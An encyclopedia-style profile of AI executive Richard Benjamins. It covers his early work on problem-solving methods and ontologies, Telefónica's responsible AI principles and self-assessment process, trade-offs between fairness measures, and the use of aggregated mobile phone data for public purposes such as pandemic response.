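# Richard Benjamins on responsible AI at Telefónica and OdiseIA

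## From knowledge engineering to corporate AI

Richard Benjamins (born 1964) is a Dutch artificial intelligence researcher and executive. Until March 2024 he was Chief Responsible AI Officer at Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, where he helped write its AI principles and put them into practice. He co-founded OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory of AI's social and ethical effects, and later RAIght.ai, a start-up that offers software for managing AI risks. He trained in an older kind of AI, in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge by hand.

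Responsible AI is the practice of finding and reducing the harm that an organisation's AI systems may do to people and society. Practitioners usually look at a use case, which is one specific purpose for an AI system, such as answering patients' questions. The same language model could also draft a canteen menu, where a mistake would matter much less.

Many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, and Benjamins could describe what happened when a large telephone company, Telefónica, tried to follow them. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, interviewed him about this in Wharton's *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica's journey towards responsible AI*. They also discussed how few people have expertise in AI ethics, and how the oversight a company needs depends on how extensively it uses AI.

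Benjamins also advised public bodies. According to the World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Richard Benjamins*, he sat on the European Commission's expert group on data sharing between businesses and governments, advised the European Parliament's AI observatory as an outside expert, and co-chaired a UNESCO council of businesses on AI ethics. These roles are evidence that his views were in demand, but not that Telefónica's method worked, and speakers often supply their own biographies. He has been fairly confident about the field. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Richard Benjamins* records that, as a panellist, he disagreed with the statement that most responsible AI programmes are unprepared for the risks of new generative AI tools.

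### Problem-solving methods

Benjamins earned a master's degree in 1988 and a doctorate in 1993, both in cognitive science at the University of Amsterdam. The years come from *Richard Benjamins*, a 2006 speaker biography from IW3C2, the committee behind the World Wide Web conferences. The university's register entry, *V.R. Benjamins, 1964*, lists the doctorate under the Faculty of Psychology and dates it 4 June 1993. B.J. Wielinga supervised the thesis, *Problem solving methods for diagnosis*.

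An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying facts and rules. Engineers collected those rules largely by interviewing specialists. In many early systems, the rules mixed facts about a subject with the order in which to reason about them, so engineers could reuse little of one system in the next. A problem-solving method is a reusable description of how to reason through a type of task, whatever the subject. Diagnosis is one such task, and a simple method for it has three steps.

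| Step | A car | A patient |
|---|---|---|
| Observe a symptom | The engine will not start | Weeks of tiredness |
| Generate possible causes | Flat battery, empty tank, failed starter motor | Low iron, underactive thyroid, poor sleep |
| Test them | The headlights shine brightly and the fuel gauge reads half full, so the mechanic checks the starter motor | Iron levels are normal and thyroid hormone is low, so the doctor looks further into the thyroid |

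Nothing in the left-hand column mentions cars or medicine, so an engineer can move the method from one to the other by keeping the steps and replacing the knowledge of which causes produce which symptoms and which test separates one cause from another. This also makes interviews with specialists easier, because the engineer knows what to ask. Getting knowledge from specialists into a usable form is called knowledge acquisition. The journal article *Problem-Solving Methods for Diagnosis and their Role in Knowledge Acquisition* (Benjamins, 1996) covers its connection with diagnosis.

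An engineer has to check that a method's assumptions hold in a new subject before reusing it. In the example, stopping at the first cause that passes a test is safe only if there is a single fault, but a patient may have low iron and a thyroid problem at once. The method also cannot find a cause that nobody put on the list. Switching on headlights is harmless, whereas some medical tests are painful or dangerous, so the order of testing matters more to a doctor than to a mechanic.

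In the blog post *The first pages of the Semantic Web*, Benjamins (2007) recalled that he was at the University of Amsterdam from 1989 to 2000, with stays of about a year at universities in São Paulo, Paris and Barcelona. One project on his old university website was about assembling problem solvers from a library of reusable methods.

### Ontologies and iSOCO

By the late 1990s Benjamins was working on ontologies, which supply the organized knowledge of each subject needed by methods that work across many subjects. In computing, an ontology is a formal, explicit description of the concepts a group of people share about a subject, including the kinds of things in it, their properties and how they relate. *Ontologies* (Benjamins, 2006), an article in Catalan for a general professional audience, uses Picasso as an example. A keyword search treats the name as a string of seven letters, but a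 program with a cultural ontology can treat Picasso as a painter, therefore an artist, and therefore a person. It can then conclude that he has a place of birth and may have been influenced by other artists, even if no document says so.

The Semantic Web was a plan to do the same for the whole web by giving its pages a layer of meaning that software could process. In 1997, on a train from Nagoya to Kyoto during an AI conference, Benjamins and the computer scientist Dieter Fensel had the idea for (KA)2, a project in which researchers on knowledge acquisition would describe their own community in this way. On Benjamins's homepage from 1998, invisible tags in the code marked one word as a first name, another as a surname and a link as an e-mail address. The definitions of these terms were in an ontology on a server in Karlsruhe. Benjamins believed that (KA)2 was the first European Semantic Web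 project, though he thought that the American researcher Jim Hendler had put up a tagged homepage even earlier.

In June 1999 he co-founded Intelligent Software Components (iSOCO), a company based on this technology, and he left Amsterdam for it the following year. By 2006 he was its director of innovation and R&D in Madrid. The ontologies he listed from this work included one for a question-and-answer service for judges, one for a news portal, and others for cultural heritage and finance.

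The application he described most fully was a search engine for the Real Instituto Elcano, a Spanish institute that publishes reports on world politics. iSOCO and the institute drew up an ontology of international relations with 70 concepts, such as country, border and army, and 120 attributes. Software then filled it with more than 100,000 entries from six websites, including the CIA World Factbook and the Spanish foreign ministry's site. The system linked the institute's reports to these entries and accepted questions in ordinary language. A visitor who asked which countries border the Netherlands got the records for Germany and Belgium, whereas an ordinary search engine of the time would have returned a list of documents.

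Benjamins judged the system's answers to questions about international relations significantly better than those of traditional search engines, but the article reports no test, question set or error rate to support this. The Elcano ontology was fairly simple to design because the Factbook supplied a starting point, and software gathered the entries with little supervision. Keeping the entries current meant rerunning that software periodically, while any change to the underlying concepts needed the institute's own experts.

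Other customers could not count on such a convenient starting point. Building an ontology was still "more an art" than a technique, in Benjamins's words, and ontology engineers were scarce. Companies wanted to know whether they had the staff to maintain one, whether they would have to duplicate their databases and how much it would all cost. Benjamins thought these questions legitimate, since such a system had to run for many years. He proposed a grid for managing risk. A company should sort each factor that drives the cost, such as the complexity of the subject, the experience of the team or the distance between its offices, by whether it is inside or outside the organisation and whether it is favourable. If an unfavourable factor is inside the company and matters, the company should act on it. If the factor is outside, the company can try to persuade others to change it or become less dependent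 on it.

None of this concerns ethics, but at Telefónica Benjamins remained interested in what an organisation must have in place before it can use an idea, and in information as something to trade. In the same article, he asked why Barcelona should not "sell" parts of its ontology of online public services to Madrid, though he added that suitable business models did not exist yet.

In September 2005, iSOCO received Spain's National Award for Computer Science. CDP, an environmental non-profit on whose board Benjamins later sat, credits the award to his work. By February 2007, according to his blog, he was spending much of his time persuading people of the merits of semantic technology. He often used the word "evangelize" for this.

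### Telefónica, AXA and Telefónica again

After iSOCO, Benjamins spent about ten years at Telefónica in executive posts in big data and analytics, including director of user modelling at Telefónica Digital. He then became Group Chief Data Officer at the insurer AXA, and later returned to Telefónica as Chief AI & Data Strategist. Telefónica's *Richard Benjamins* and CDP both give this order, but most of the dates are unclear, and neither source dates the move to AXA. He was still at iSOCO in March 2006, when he submitted the article on ontologies. If the ten years at Telefónica ran without a break before AXA, he cannot have moved to the insurer before 2016.

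At Telefónica he also founded Big Data for Social Good, an area that put company data to public use, and later one for AI for Society and Environment. His last title there was Chief Responsible AI Officer. He probably took it in 2021 or later, because a biography in MIT Sloan Management Review that mentions his 2021 book *A Data-Driven Company* still lists him as chief AI and data strategist. The World Economic Forum and EIT Digital, a European innovation organisation, both give March 2024 as the end date, and Telefónica now lists him as a former officer.

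### RAIght.ai and the present posts

According to his published biographies, Benjamins's role at RAIght.ai came after his time at Telefónica. MWC Barcelona's *Richard Benjamins*, a speaker page from the mobile industry's trade fair, dates from after March 2024 and gives his title as "CEO and Founder" in the heading but co-CEO in the text. Co-CEO is more likely, because the World Economic Forum's *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia* lists Idoia Salazar, the president of OdiseIA, as co-founder and co-CEO of the same company.

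The most detailed outside record of the business is IRCAI's *RAIGHT AI* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI projects. IRCAI is a research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices. The entry describes a Spanish limited company, RAIGHT AI, S.L., whose platform lets organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of their AI. The platform combines machine learning and generative AI with the requirements of the EU's 2024 AI Act and of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It offers automated benchmarking and guided procedures, and is aimed at regulated sectors such as healthcare, finance and public administration.

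That establishes that the company existed in 2025 and what it was offering, but not whether the product reduces anyone's risk. The entry lists five general documents under relevant research, including the OECD's AI principles and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, but no study of the platform itself. It names no customer. It lists funding, customers and public exposure as the company's needs, as one would expect of a young firm looking for a market.

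The World Economic Forum lists Benjamins as chair of EIT Digital's supervisory board, a trustee of CDP Europe, and a board member of Flowminder, a non-profit that uses data for social purposes. The page is undated apart from a 2026 copyright line, so he may no longer hold all of these posts. EIT Digital says it is one of nine innovation communities under the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, an EU body. Benjamins succeeded Linnar Viik, who had served as chair for six years, at some point after leaving Telefónica.

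His position at OdiseIA is less clear. He was the observatory's vice president while he was Telefónica's Chief AI & Data Strategist, as CDP recorded at the time. After March 2024, EIT Digital and MWC Barcelona both introduced him as its CEO. The World Economic Forum's page calls him vice president in the heading and CEO in the biography, apparently because the heading is older. On 5 October 2026, OdiseIA (2026) announced OdiseIA4Human, a campaign to get people to treat AI as an ally and not as a threat. Its two backers are OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good, which a closing note in the press release describes as an evolution of OdiseIA. Salazar is president and CEO of OdiseIA4Good, and the release does not mention Benjamins. It lists the two bodies separately, so he may still run OdiseIA, but the last title that can be dated with some confidence is CEO of OdiseIA, after he left Telefónica.

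## How Telefónica checks its AI systems

Telefónica published its AI principles on 31 October 2018, after its Executive Committee approved them, according to a press release carried by EuropaWire (2018). A year later, *Responsible AI by Design in Practice* (Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra, 2019) explained what the four principles required of a company with 127,000 employees in 24 countries.

- Fair AI must not discriminate against people by race, ethnic origin, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or any other personal condition. Developers have to consider a model's effect on people as well as its error rate.
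- Transparent and explainable AI means telling people what data a system uses and why, telling them when they are dealing with a machine, and giving them some understanding of how it reached a decision.
- Human-centric AI stays under human control and does not harm human rights or progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- Privacy and security by design means that teams deal with both throughout a system's life, starting with its design.

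The principles also apply to AI that Telefónica buys from other companies.

None of the four covers safety or robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly when conditions change or someone attacks it. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, published six months later, cover both. Benjamins and colleagues explained that they wanted principles for what makes AI different from other technology, and that they had left out matters beyond the telecoms sector. They wrote that safety and robustness were important in running mobile antennas, but that this was not specific to AI.

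This is reasonable for antennas but less convincing for machine learning, which can fail in ways that older software does not. In an example from the same paper, researchers slightly altered a stop sign, and the vision systems of autonomous vehicles read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Benjamins and colleagues treated such attacks as a security matter. A model can also fail without an attack, for instance because customers' habits have changed since its training, and no principle dealt with that directly.

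By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published AI principles. *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (Benjamins, 2020) offered three steps for choosing among them. An organisation first sets aside issues that governments should handle, including the future of work, legal liability, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power and wealth. Next, it separates intended from unintended consequences and writes its principles for the unintended ones, such as bias, because intended uses are explicit decisions that the organisation can control. Finally, it decides whether to cover everything that matters in an AI system, including safety, or only the problems specific to AI. These decisions depend partly on the sector, as aviation companies will put a high value on safety, and insurers on fairness and explanations.

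AI's effect on jobs is less clearly a matter for governments. A telephone company itself decides to replace call-centre staff with a chatbot, even if only a government can run unemployment insurance. Liability is more clearly a government matter, and Benjamins again left it to governments and international institutions in *From AI Principles to Responsible AI*, a post on Telefónica's website. He also recognised that the distinction between intended and unintended consequences is not fixed. Once an organisation knows how to prevent a side effect and it keeps appearing, he wrote, people may come to regard it as intended.

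### One product's path through the method

Responsible AI by Design is Telefónica's method for applying the principles. It consists of the principles themselves, training, a questionnaire, technical tools and a governance model. To see how these fit together, suppose Telefónica built a model to decide which customers may pay for a phone in instalments.

Telefónica first trains the people who design such products and the procurement staff who buy AI from suppliers. Its online course takes about an hour and covers machine learning, bias, the principles, the tools and worked assessments of products. Its undated *Approach to the Responsible Use of AI*, which cites work from 2020, also describes a shorter version of the course, with three ten-minute modules, and workshops for each business unit that uses AI.

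At the design stage, the product manager fills in an online questionnaire of 12 questions that AI and human rights experts wrote together. For the instalment model, the manager would have to consider whether the data contain a proxy, a harmless-looking variable that stands in for a sensitive one, as a postcode may for ethnic origin. The manager then receives an email with the answers, any recommendations and a list of issues to resolve or revisit. The European Commission's assessment list contains questions but no recommendations. For privacy and security, the questionnaire refers the manager to the data protection officer and the chief information security officer, who already had their own procedures. Telefónica logs every completed questionnaire for inspection and statistics.

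Some of the questions are impossible to answer without software. Telefónica combined its own tools with open-source ones such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML. One way to explain an opaque model is to train a simple model to imitate it. Engineers would train a decision tree on the same customer data to predict the opaque model's decisions, and the tree's branches would show roughly which facts lead to a refusal. Because the tree only approximates the opaque model, it may show the wrong reason for a particular customer.

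Suppose a tool shows that the model rejects many reliable payers in one group, and the manager does not know whether this is acceptable. The manager takes the question to the Responsible AI Champion, the employee product teams consult first about a concern. If they cannot settle it, the question goes to a multidisciplinary group of experts within the company, and then possibly to the Responsible Business Office, which brings together department directors at global level. The Champion and both levels of escalation appear in Benjamins's 2020 paper but not in the 2019 one, where product teams are promised only "support" when a question raises concern.

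According to Telefónica, a case reaches the Responsible Business Office if it could damage the company's reputation. That is an odd test for a method meant to protect people. An unfair refusal that no journalist hears about harms the customer just as much, but under this rule it would stay with the experts.

### Self-control or committees

An issue is escalated only if the product manager has a doubt about it. Benjamins and colleagues designed the process this way because they believed self-control would be a better start than control by committees. In their view, committees slow innovation in a fast-moving market, whereas training would change how employees thought about AI without imposing many controls. They accepted that the method might delay a launch slightly, but expected it to lead to fewer harmful mistakes and to products that the public would accept more readily. Telefónica still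 defends self-regulation more generally. Its *Generative AI and the EU Pact* calls self-regulation a necessary complement to law because innovation moves faster than institutions.

No committee could know every product in 24 countries, and a manager who understands bias may drop a bad idea before anyone has to review it. But the method relies on people judging their own work, often with a launch date approaching. A manager will not report a problem they haven't noticed, and a careless one can tick the right boxes. Somebody outside the team could check the answers later by reading the log of questionnaires.

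DataEthics' *How Telefonica Works With Responsible AI* (2019) reported that the process had no independent external evaluation in late 2019. Geert Paemen, Telefónica's director of sustainability, said it would be very difficult to build one into a product's design. That may be true, but an outsider could still have examined a sample of finished products.

As a panellist for MIT Sloan Management Review, Benjamins agreed that mature responsible AI programmes minimise system failures, since they force teams to consider how severe, widespread and likely a failure would be. But he acknowledged that detecting a failure does not prevent it. Organisations with mature programmes would probably act, he wrote, though this was "not a guarantee, especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model". The instalment model could easily be such a case, because the unfair version is more profitable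 if turning away reliable payers in one group costs less than assessing them properly.

Benjamins's answers conflict on what a company should do when it cannot reduce a harm. In one answer, he disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation, because a company that stops wasting money on products nobody should want has more to spend on good ones. He said in the same answer that a company that cannot reduce a harm must make an explicit, risk-based decision on whether to continue. In his answer about top management, he said the company should keep such a product out of production. Only the first rule would allow a company to launch the unfair instalment model. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper gives the Responsible Business Office an explicit power to stop a launch.

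Benjamins strongly agreed that companies should tie responsible AI to corporate social responsibility, because the environmental, social and governance team usually already has staff, a budget and objectives. He thought that in most companies this team had only weak links with the technical AI teams. To bring them together, he suggested appointing a chief responsible AI officer, perhaps temporarily, and he later held that title.

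He also strongly agreed that responsible AI programmes effectively address the risks of AI tools from third parties, but he gave only reasons why they should, and no evidence that they do. Companies buy many of their tools or build on open-source software, so he compared the problem to carbon accounting, in which emissions from suppliers and customers usually matter more than a company's own. That is a good reason to include procurement staff in the training, as Telefónica did.

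### Luca Ethics and the conflict between fairness measures

Luca Ethics was Telefónica's tool for finding and reducing bias in models that sort people into categories, such as accept and refuse. According to Benjamins and colleagues, it first measured the bias in an existing model with several standard statistics. It then adjusted the threshold, which is the score a person needs for acceptance, separately for each group until qualified people in every group had the same chance of being accepted, a condition researchers call equal opportunity. Among the thresholds that met this condition, it looked for those that gave the best performance. Engineers can leave the model unchanged, so the approach suits systems already in use, although Benjamins and colleagues noted that correcting the data or the training process performs better.

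The following numbers are invented. Groups A and B each contain 100 qualified people, who would keep up the payments on a phone, and 100 unqualified people, who would not.

| | Group A | Group B, same threshold as A | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Share of accepted people who are qualified | 80 of 90 (89%) | 60 of 70 (86%) | 80 of 98 (82%) |
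| Share of the whole group accepted | 90 of 200 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |

With a single threshold, a reliable payer has an 80% chance of acceptance in group A and 60% in group B. Lowering B's threshold closes that gap and gives 20 more reliable payers a phone, but it also accepts eight more people who will not keep up their payments. The two groups' acceptance rates for unreliable payers, which were equal before, now differ. Among accepted customers, the gap between the groups in the share who are reliable payers grows from about 3 percentage points to 7. The model may also refuse a customer in A whose score would have been high enough in B.

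This happens because the scores separate reliable from unreliable payers less well in B. Accepting 80 reliable payers there means also accepting 18 unreliable ones, compared with 10 in A. Moving the threshold cannot change that, though better information about people in B might. The tool also requires data on which group each customer belongs to, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin and religion.

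Equally good scores for every group would not always end the conflict. Benjamins and colleagues discuss three criteria for fairness between groups:

- Independence: the model accepts the same share of each group.
- Separation: qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in each group, and so do unqualified people.
- Sufficiency: the same share of accepted people is qualified in each group.

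They write that it is impossible to meet all three at once. That is slightly too strong. A and B have the same proportion of qualified people, so a model that is equally accurate for both could do it. Once the proportions differ, no model that accepts at least some qualified people can meet all three. Suppose group C has 200 people, of whom only 50 are qualified. The model accepts 50 people from A and 50 from C, and 40 of each 50 are qualified. Independence and sufficiency both hold, but a qualified person has a 40% chance of acceptance in A and an 80% chance in C. To close that gap, the model would have to accept different shares of the two groups, or the share of qualified people among those accepted would have to differ.

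Somebody therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. Equal opportunity is a sensible choice where the main harm is refusing people who deserve acceptance. It is less obviously right for credit, because accepting people who cannot repay harms them too. Benjamins and his colleagues hoped for a single measure of fairness, which would make models easier to compare, but choosing its formula would still involve deciding which inequality matters most. Their paper does not name any product whose bias Luca Ethics reduced, or give figures from before and after its use.

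### Choices and responsibility

In *A choices framework for the responsible use of AI* (2020), Benjamins argued that organisations developing or applying AI have choices that lead to more or less responsible use, whereas popular media often present AI as ethical or unethical in itself. He argued that organisations would decide better if they approached these choices methodically. The cases he cited include a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it showed bias against women, and a Dutch court's ban on government software for detecting welfare fraud.

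He also cited the journalists at ProPublica who analysed COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. This is the best-known example of fairness measures conflicting. ProPublica objected that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and its makers replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

In the instalment example, a company chooses whether to automate the decision, which data to use, which fairness measure to apply, and whether refused customers can appeal to a person. Treating these as the company's choices makes it harder to blame the algorithm. It also raises a problem for Benjamins's advice to write principles for unintended consequences. If a manager has seen the table above and keeps the single threshold, turning away more reliable payers in B can hardly be called unintended.

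### Changes up to 2026

Telefónica approved a company-wide AI governance model in 2023, while Benjamins still worked there. In *Telefónica is revolutionising compliance with artificial intelligence*, Crespo de la Mata writes from the Compliance department's point of view and credits that department with driving the change. If so, the change partly answers the objection about self-control, because the head of Compliance reports to the board of directors and not to the product teams.

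According to its undated page on the current model, Telefónica first identifies the AI systems it uses, then assesses their risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment, decides how to reduce those risks, and finally verifies before launch that each system meets the requirements. This last check goes further than the old self-assessment, although Telefónica does not say there who carries it out. The page's diagram has four levels, up to the Executive Committee, but its labels concern data protection, so AI cases may follow a different route.

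In June 2024, three months after Benjamins left, Telefónica revised its principles. *Telefonica Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2024) lists six, including a new one on the environment and a fuller one on accountability, which covers suppliers and calls for records that auditors can use. Robustness against attacks and manipulation now appears under privacy and security, and the accountability principle commits the company to trying to keep systems working correctly throughout their life cycle. These provisions cover much of what the 2019 paper had defended leaving out. Telefónica's *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles* attributes the revision to experience since 2018, generative AI, the EU AI Act and the company's environmental commitments.

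Telefónica's promises about bias became more modest. In an earlier infographic, the company guaranteed "no discriminatory elements when AI learns and algorithms decide". In the 2024 text, it speaks instead of working to minimise the likelihood that training data create or reinforce bias. The new wording is more honest, because no company could have kept the old promise under every measure of fairness, but customers would find it harder to hold Telefónica to it.

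The Champion's job has changed too. Telefónica's earlier account described a single point of contact for questions about AI and ethics. Its 2024 training plan describes Champions who are responsible for AI in each business unit and have their own training programme. They should know the products better, but they may also find it harder to challenge colleagues in the same unit. Telefónica's January slide deck, *Beyond automation responsible AI in business unveiled* (2024), lists the Champion, an AI ethics committee and an AI Office as "new roles". The company's July account of its arrangements mentions the Champions and a group of expert advisers, but does not name the committee or the Office.

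Telefónica's Antonio Muñoz Marcos has since questioned another part of self-control, its reliance on self-declaration. A questionnaire doesn't cover systems that nobody declares. In *AI regulation*, he argues that companies need an inventory of their AI systems and can build it through automated monitoring instead.

There is still very little evidence about results. The 2019 and 2020 papers describe the method but report no measured outcomes. Telefónica's *Consolidated Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the AI principles and governance rules among its consumer protection policies, but the actions, metrics and targets in that chapter concern privacy, children and access to services. Elsewhere in the report, Telefónica says that 73,957 employees took its general ethics course in 2025 and counts 17,219 supplier audits on subjects such as working conditions and data protection, but neither number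 measures whether the company's AI treats people fairly.

Telefónica also described its AI governance programme to the European Data Protection Supervisor in Brussels on 20 November 2025. The minutes (EDPS, 2026) record no assessment of it. There appears to be no public independent audit of Responsible AI by Design, and no published count of questionnaires completed, cases escalated, or products changed or stopped. Muñoz Marcos wants companies to develop indicators such as fewer incidents and complaints. If Telefónica still logs every questionnaire, it could publish simpler figures now, starting with how many product managers reported a doubt.

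## Company data for business and for the public

Many large companies struggle to get AI working, which they must do before they can check whether it is fair. In *A Data-Driven Company* (2021), Benjamins takes their executives through 21 decisions about technology, organisation, business, people and ethics, and gives the pros and cons of the options for each. According to LID Publishing's page for the book, it covers how to fund the work, organise the data team, measure results and expand, and the difficulties are surprisingly similar across sectors. Benjamins had worked in two of these sectors, at Telefónica and AXA.

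A company must decide who its chief data officer reports to. An officer who reports to the head of IT is close to the systems that hold the data, but colleagues may treat data as a technical matter and leave it to IT. Under the head of marketing, projects are more likely to earn money soon, but other departments may doubt that they will get their turn. The chief executive can order every department to hand over its data but has little time for disputes about databases. The best choice depends on what is holding the company back. If departments refuse to share data, the officer's boss needs authority more than technical knowledge.

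Funding raises a similar problem. A department will pay for a model that helps it sell more phones, but not for cleaning up customer records that five other departments will also use. Central funding solves this at first, but later departments ask for anything that is free. Charging them shows which projects they want enough to pay for.

The value of data work is easy to overstate. Suppose a phone company's model picks out 20,000 customers who may leave. The company gives a random half of them a €5 credit, and 9% of that half leave, compared with 12% of the others, so the credit kept about 300 customers. If each is worth €200, the gain is €60,000, but the credits cost €50,000, which leaves €10,000 to pay for the data team. Without the other half for comparison, the company might have claimed that the credit kept all 9,100 recipients who stayed.

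Dialogue Review's *Putting data in the driving seat* describes a similar progression. A company first tries out data and AI on a problem, then learns to treat data as a strategic asset, and eventually bases many important decisions on it. During the middle phase, its leaders have to break down data silos, which are stores of data that one department keeps to itself.

Such advice rests largely on experience, and companies that succeed with data may differ from the rest in many other ways. The problem persists. LID Publishing markets *The AI-Driven Company*, apparently a new edition for the generative AI era, to readers tired of "endless pilots that never scale".

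### Selling data and sharing it

Benjamins (2021), in *Why do organizations want to become data-driven, and AI powered?*, recalled that companies had hoped big data would improve their main business, support new products and even create new businesses. Telefónica's network gave it data it could sell. A phone company has to know roughly where each phone is to connect calls, and its records of these locations also show how people move around a country.

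Highways England, which ran England's main roads, bought such information from Telefónica through a public tender. The European Commission's expert group on business-to-government data sharing, which included Benjamins, listed the contract as good practice in *Towards a European strategy on business-to-government data sharing for the public interest* (2020). Business-to-government data sharing means giving public bodies access to company data, or to findings drawn from it, for a public purpose. Highways England got round-the-clock access to findings from a year of O2 customers' movements. O2 was Telefónica's British network at the time. Collecting the data took seven days instead of six months. The group estimated the saving at millions of pounds a year but gave no breakdown.

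Big Data for Social Good, the area Benjamins founded at Telefónica, applied the same kind of data to health, disasters and development. In *Telco Big Data and Healthcare*, Benjamins argued for this work by counting the indicators that measure progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Of 241 indicators, only 98 had regularly produced data, 50 had a method but no data, and 78 had no international method. Phone records could fill some of those gaps, especially in poorer countries with few official statistics. *Understanding Migration Flows with Mobile Data* (de Alarcon, 2019) quotes Telefónica's chairman as saying that 80% of the world's 6 billion mobile phones were in developing countries.

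In an early example, Telefónica's researchers studied how people in Mexico moved during the H1N1 flu outbreak, according to the World Economic Forum's *Big data* (2017). Pedro de Alarcon was head of Big Data for Social Good by February 2019, so Benjamins had probably handed that work over before the Covid-19 pandemic began.

### How phone records become counts

Aggregated mobile data are counts of phones or of movements between areas, published for groups rather than individuals. *Technical Considerations* (2019), a guide in the mobile industry's toolkit for projects that use such data, describes how an operator can turn raw network data into these counts.

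1. The network records a code for each phone, the antenna it is using and the time.
2. The operator replaces the code with a pseudonym, so that analysts can follow a phone without knowing whose it is.
3. Analysts assign each antenna to a district and decide how long a phone must stay there for the visit to count.
4. They count the phones that moved from one district to another in a given period.
5. They withhold any count below a minimum, then scale up the others to estimate the whole population, since not everyone is a customer.

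Suppose an operator with a third of the market counts movements between two districts, North and South, and withholds any count below 15.

| Movement | Phones counted | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| North to South, 7–9 a.m. | 1,240 | 3,720 |
| South to North, 7–9 a.m. | 310 | 930 |
| North to South, 2–4 a.m. | 6 | Withheld |
| South to North, 2–4 a.m. | 18 | 54 |

A transport planner can see that most morning traffic goes to South, but nobody outside the company learns about the six phones that went there at night. This works only if the operator applies the minimum before scaling up. Otherwise the six phones would become 18 and meet the minimum. Publishing totals can also reveal the hidden number. If the operator published a total of 72 for the night, a reader could subtract 54 to get 18, then divide by three to get six.

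Larger counts can also reveal people's whereabouts. If 20 phones leave a women's shelter one evening and all go to the same district, the count passes the minimum but still shows where everyone went. Someone who compares the counts for two areas that differ by a single farmhouse may learn whether its occupants were at home. Larger areas, longer periods and small random changes to the counts reduce these risks but make the data less useful.

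The pseudonymised records in the second step are even riskier. If a phone spends every night near one antenna and every working day near another, that pattern may match only one person. An operator that shares only counts keeps these records inside the company, but it still has to process them.

### Phone data in the pandemic

When governments imposed lockdowns in 2020, they wanted to know whether people were staying at home. Spain's national statistics institute (INE) worked with Orange, Telefónica and Vodafone to analyse the positions of more than 80% of the country's phones. Its results page, *Mobility Data*, covers every other day from 16 March and every day from 31 March, and anyone can download the data on movements between areas.

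Telefónica Deutschland announced in *Data anonymisation* (2020) that Telefónica supported the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health body, with analyses of anonymised and aggregated movement data. Gil Lizasoain (2022) wrote in *Big data for a better future* that Telefónica gave governments in the countries where it operated the frequent, rapid findings on mobility they needed to measure the effect of social distancing and lockdowns.

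Telefónica also worked with the bank BBVA and the electricity company Iberdrola on the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, from March to August 2020. According to BBVA Research's *Impact of COVID in Spain with data on mobility, electricity demand* (2020), the three companies shared analyses of daily card payments, companies' electricity use and mobility. Combining these could show more than any one of them alone. For example, if people were travelling to work again but factories were still using little electricity, the rise in mobility would be weaker evidence of an economic recovery.

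Benjamins co-wrote a 2020 article on using phone data against COVID-19 with some two dozen researchers from universities, companies and other organisations. They divided governments' questions into four areas: what is happening now, what caused it, what will probably happen next and what effect a measure has had. They also argued that governments had been slow to use phone data, partly because officials had trouble getting access to the data and lacked the skills to interpret them.

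The evidence that governments received the data is much stronger than the evidence that the data helped. Phone counts could show that travel between two provinces fell after a stay-at-home order, but not how much of the fall was due to the order, since frightened people may have stayed at home anyway. They also could not show how many infections the fall prevented, because antenna records do not distinguish people who shared a meal from people who passed in the street. Phone counts are also an inexact measure of how many people travelled, because many young children have no phone and some adults carry two.

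Researchers have since combined mobility data with infection figures to study the timing and effects of Spain's restrictions in the first wave, which makes the data valuable for preparing for the next pandemic. To show that the data improved decisions in 2020, Telefónica would need examples of governments that tightened or lifted a restriction because of it, and clear public examples are scarce.

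### Privacy and consent

Telefónica Deutschland answered privacy concerns by saying that its analyses allowed no conclusions about specific individuals. If an operator prepares its counts carefully, that is a good answer to the fear that the state will track people. It does not answer the complaint that nobody asked customers, who had signed up only for a phone contract, whether their movements could be studied. Alberto Alemanno, who wrote the foreword to the expert group's report as its rapporteur, acknowledged that citizens' role in most data-sharing schemes was "limited and ancillary".

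Data can harm groups even when no individual can be identified. For example, a district where many people kept moving during lockdown might get more police patrols, although its residents were cleaners and nurses who could not work from home.

As remedies, the expert group proposed that companies could share findings instead of raw data, or let a public body send a question to their database and receive only the answer. It also proposed giving the public a say in which problems the data are used for, and easy ways to donate their own data. The group argued that governments should weigh the harm of not using data, for instance when data could speed up help after an earthquake. This is a fair point, but it is much weaker for planning a road than for emergencies. Benjamins told a health audience that "benefits always come with risk".

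EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, insists that EU data protection law must apply in full whenever companies share personal data, and that new rules on sharing must not create new legal grounds for using that data. It also calls for a tighter definition of a public emergency, because a government could otherwise use a loosely defined one to keep collecting data for years.

### The expert group and the Data Act

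The Commission set up the expert group in November 2018 with 23 members from companies, universities and public bodies. The group found that most business-to-government data sharing consisted of isolated, short-term projects. It recommended that every EU country have a body to advise on and oversee sharing, and that companies and public bodies appoint data stewards. The stewards would look for useful partnerships, answer requests and have the authority to approve them. Benjamins joined a steering committee to plan a network of these stewards.

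The group also asked the Commission to explore a law requiring companies to share existing data for certain purposes, including emergencies, environmental protection and official statistics. It cited some evidence that companies resisted sharing, or shared on their own terms, when they had no duty to share. Sharing would not always be free, and the group considered four levels of payment: nothing, the cost of supplying the data, that cost plus a fair return, and the market price. Data for natural disasters and humanitarian crises would be free.

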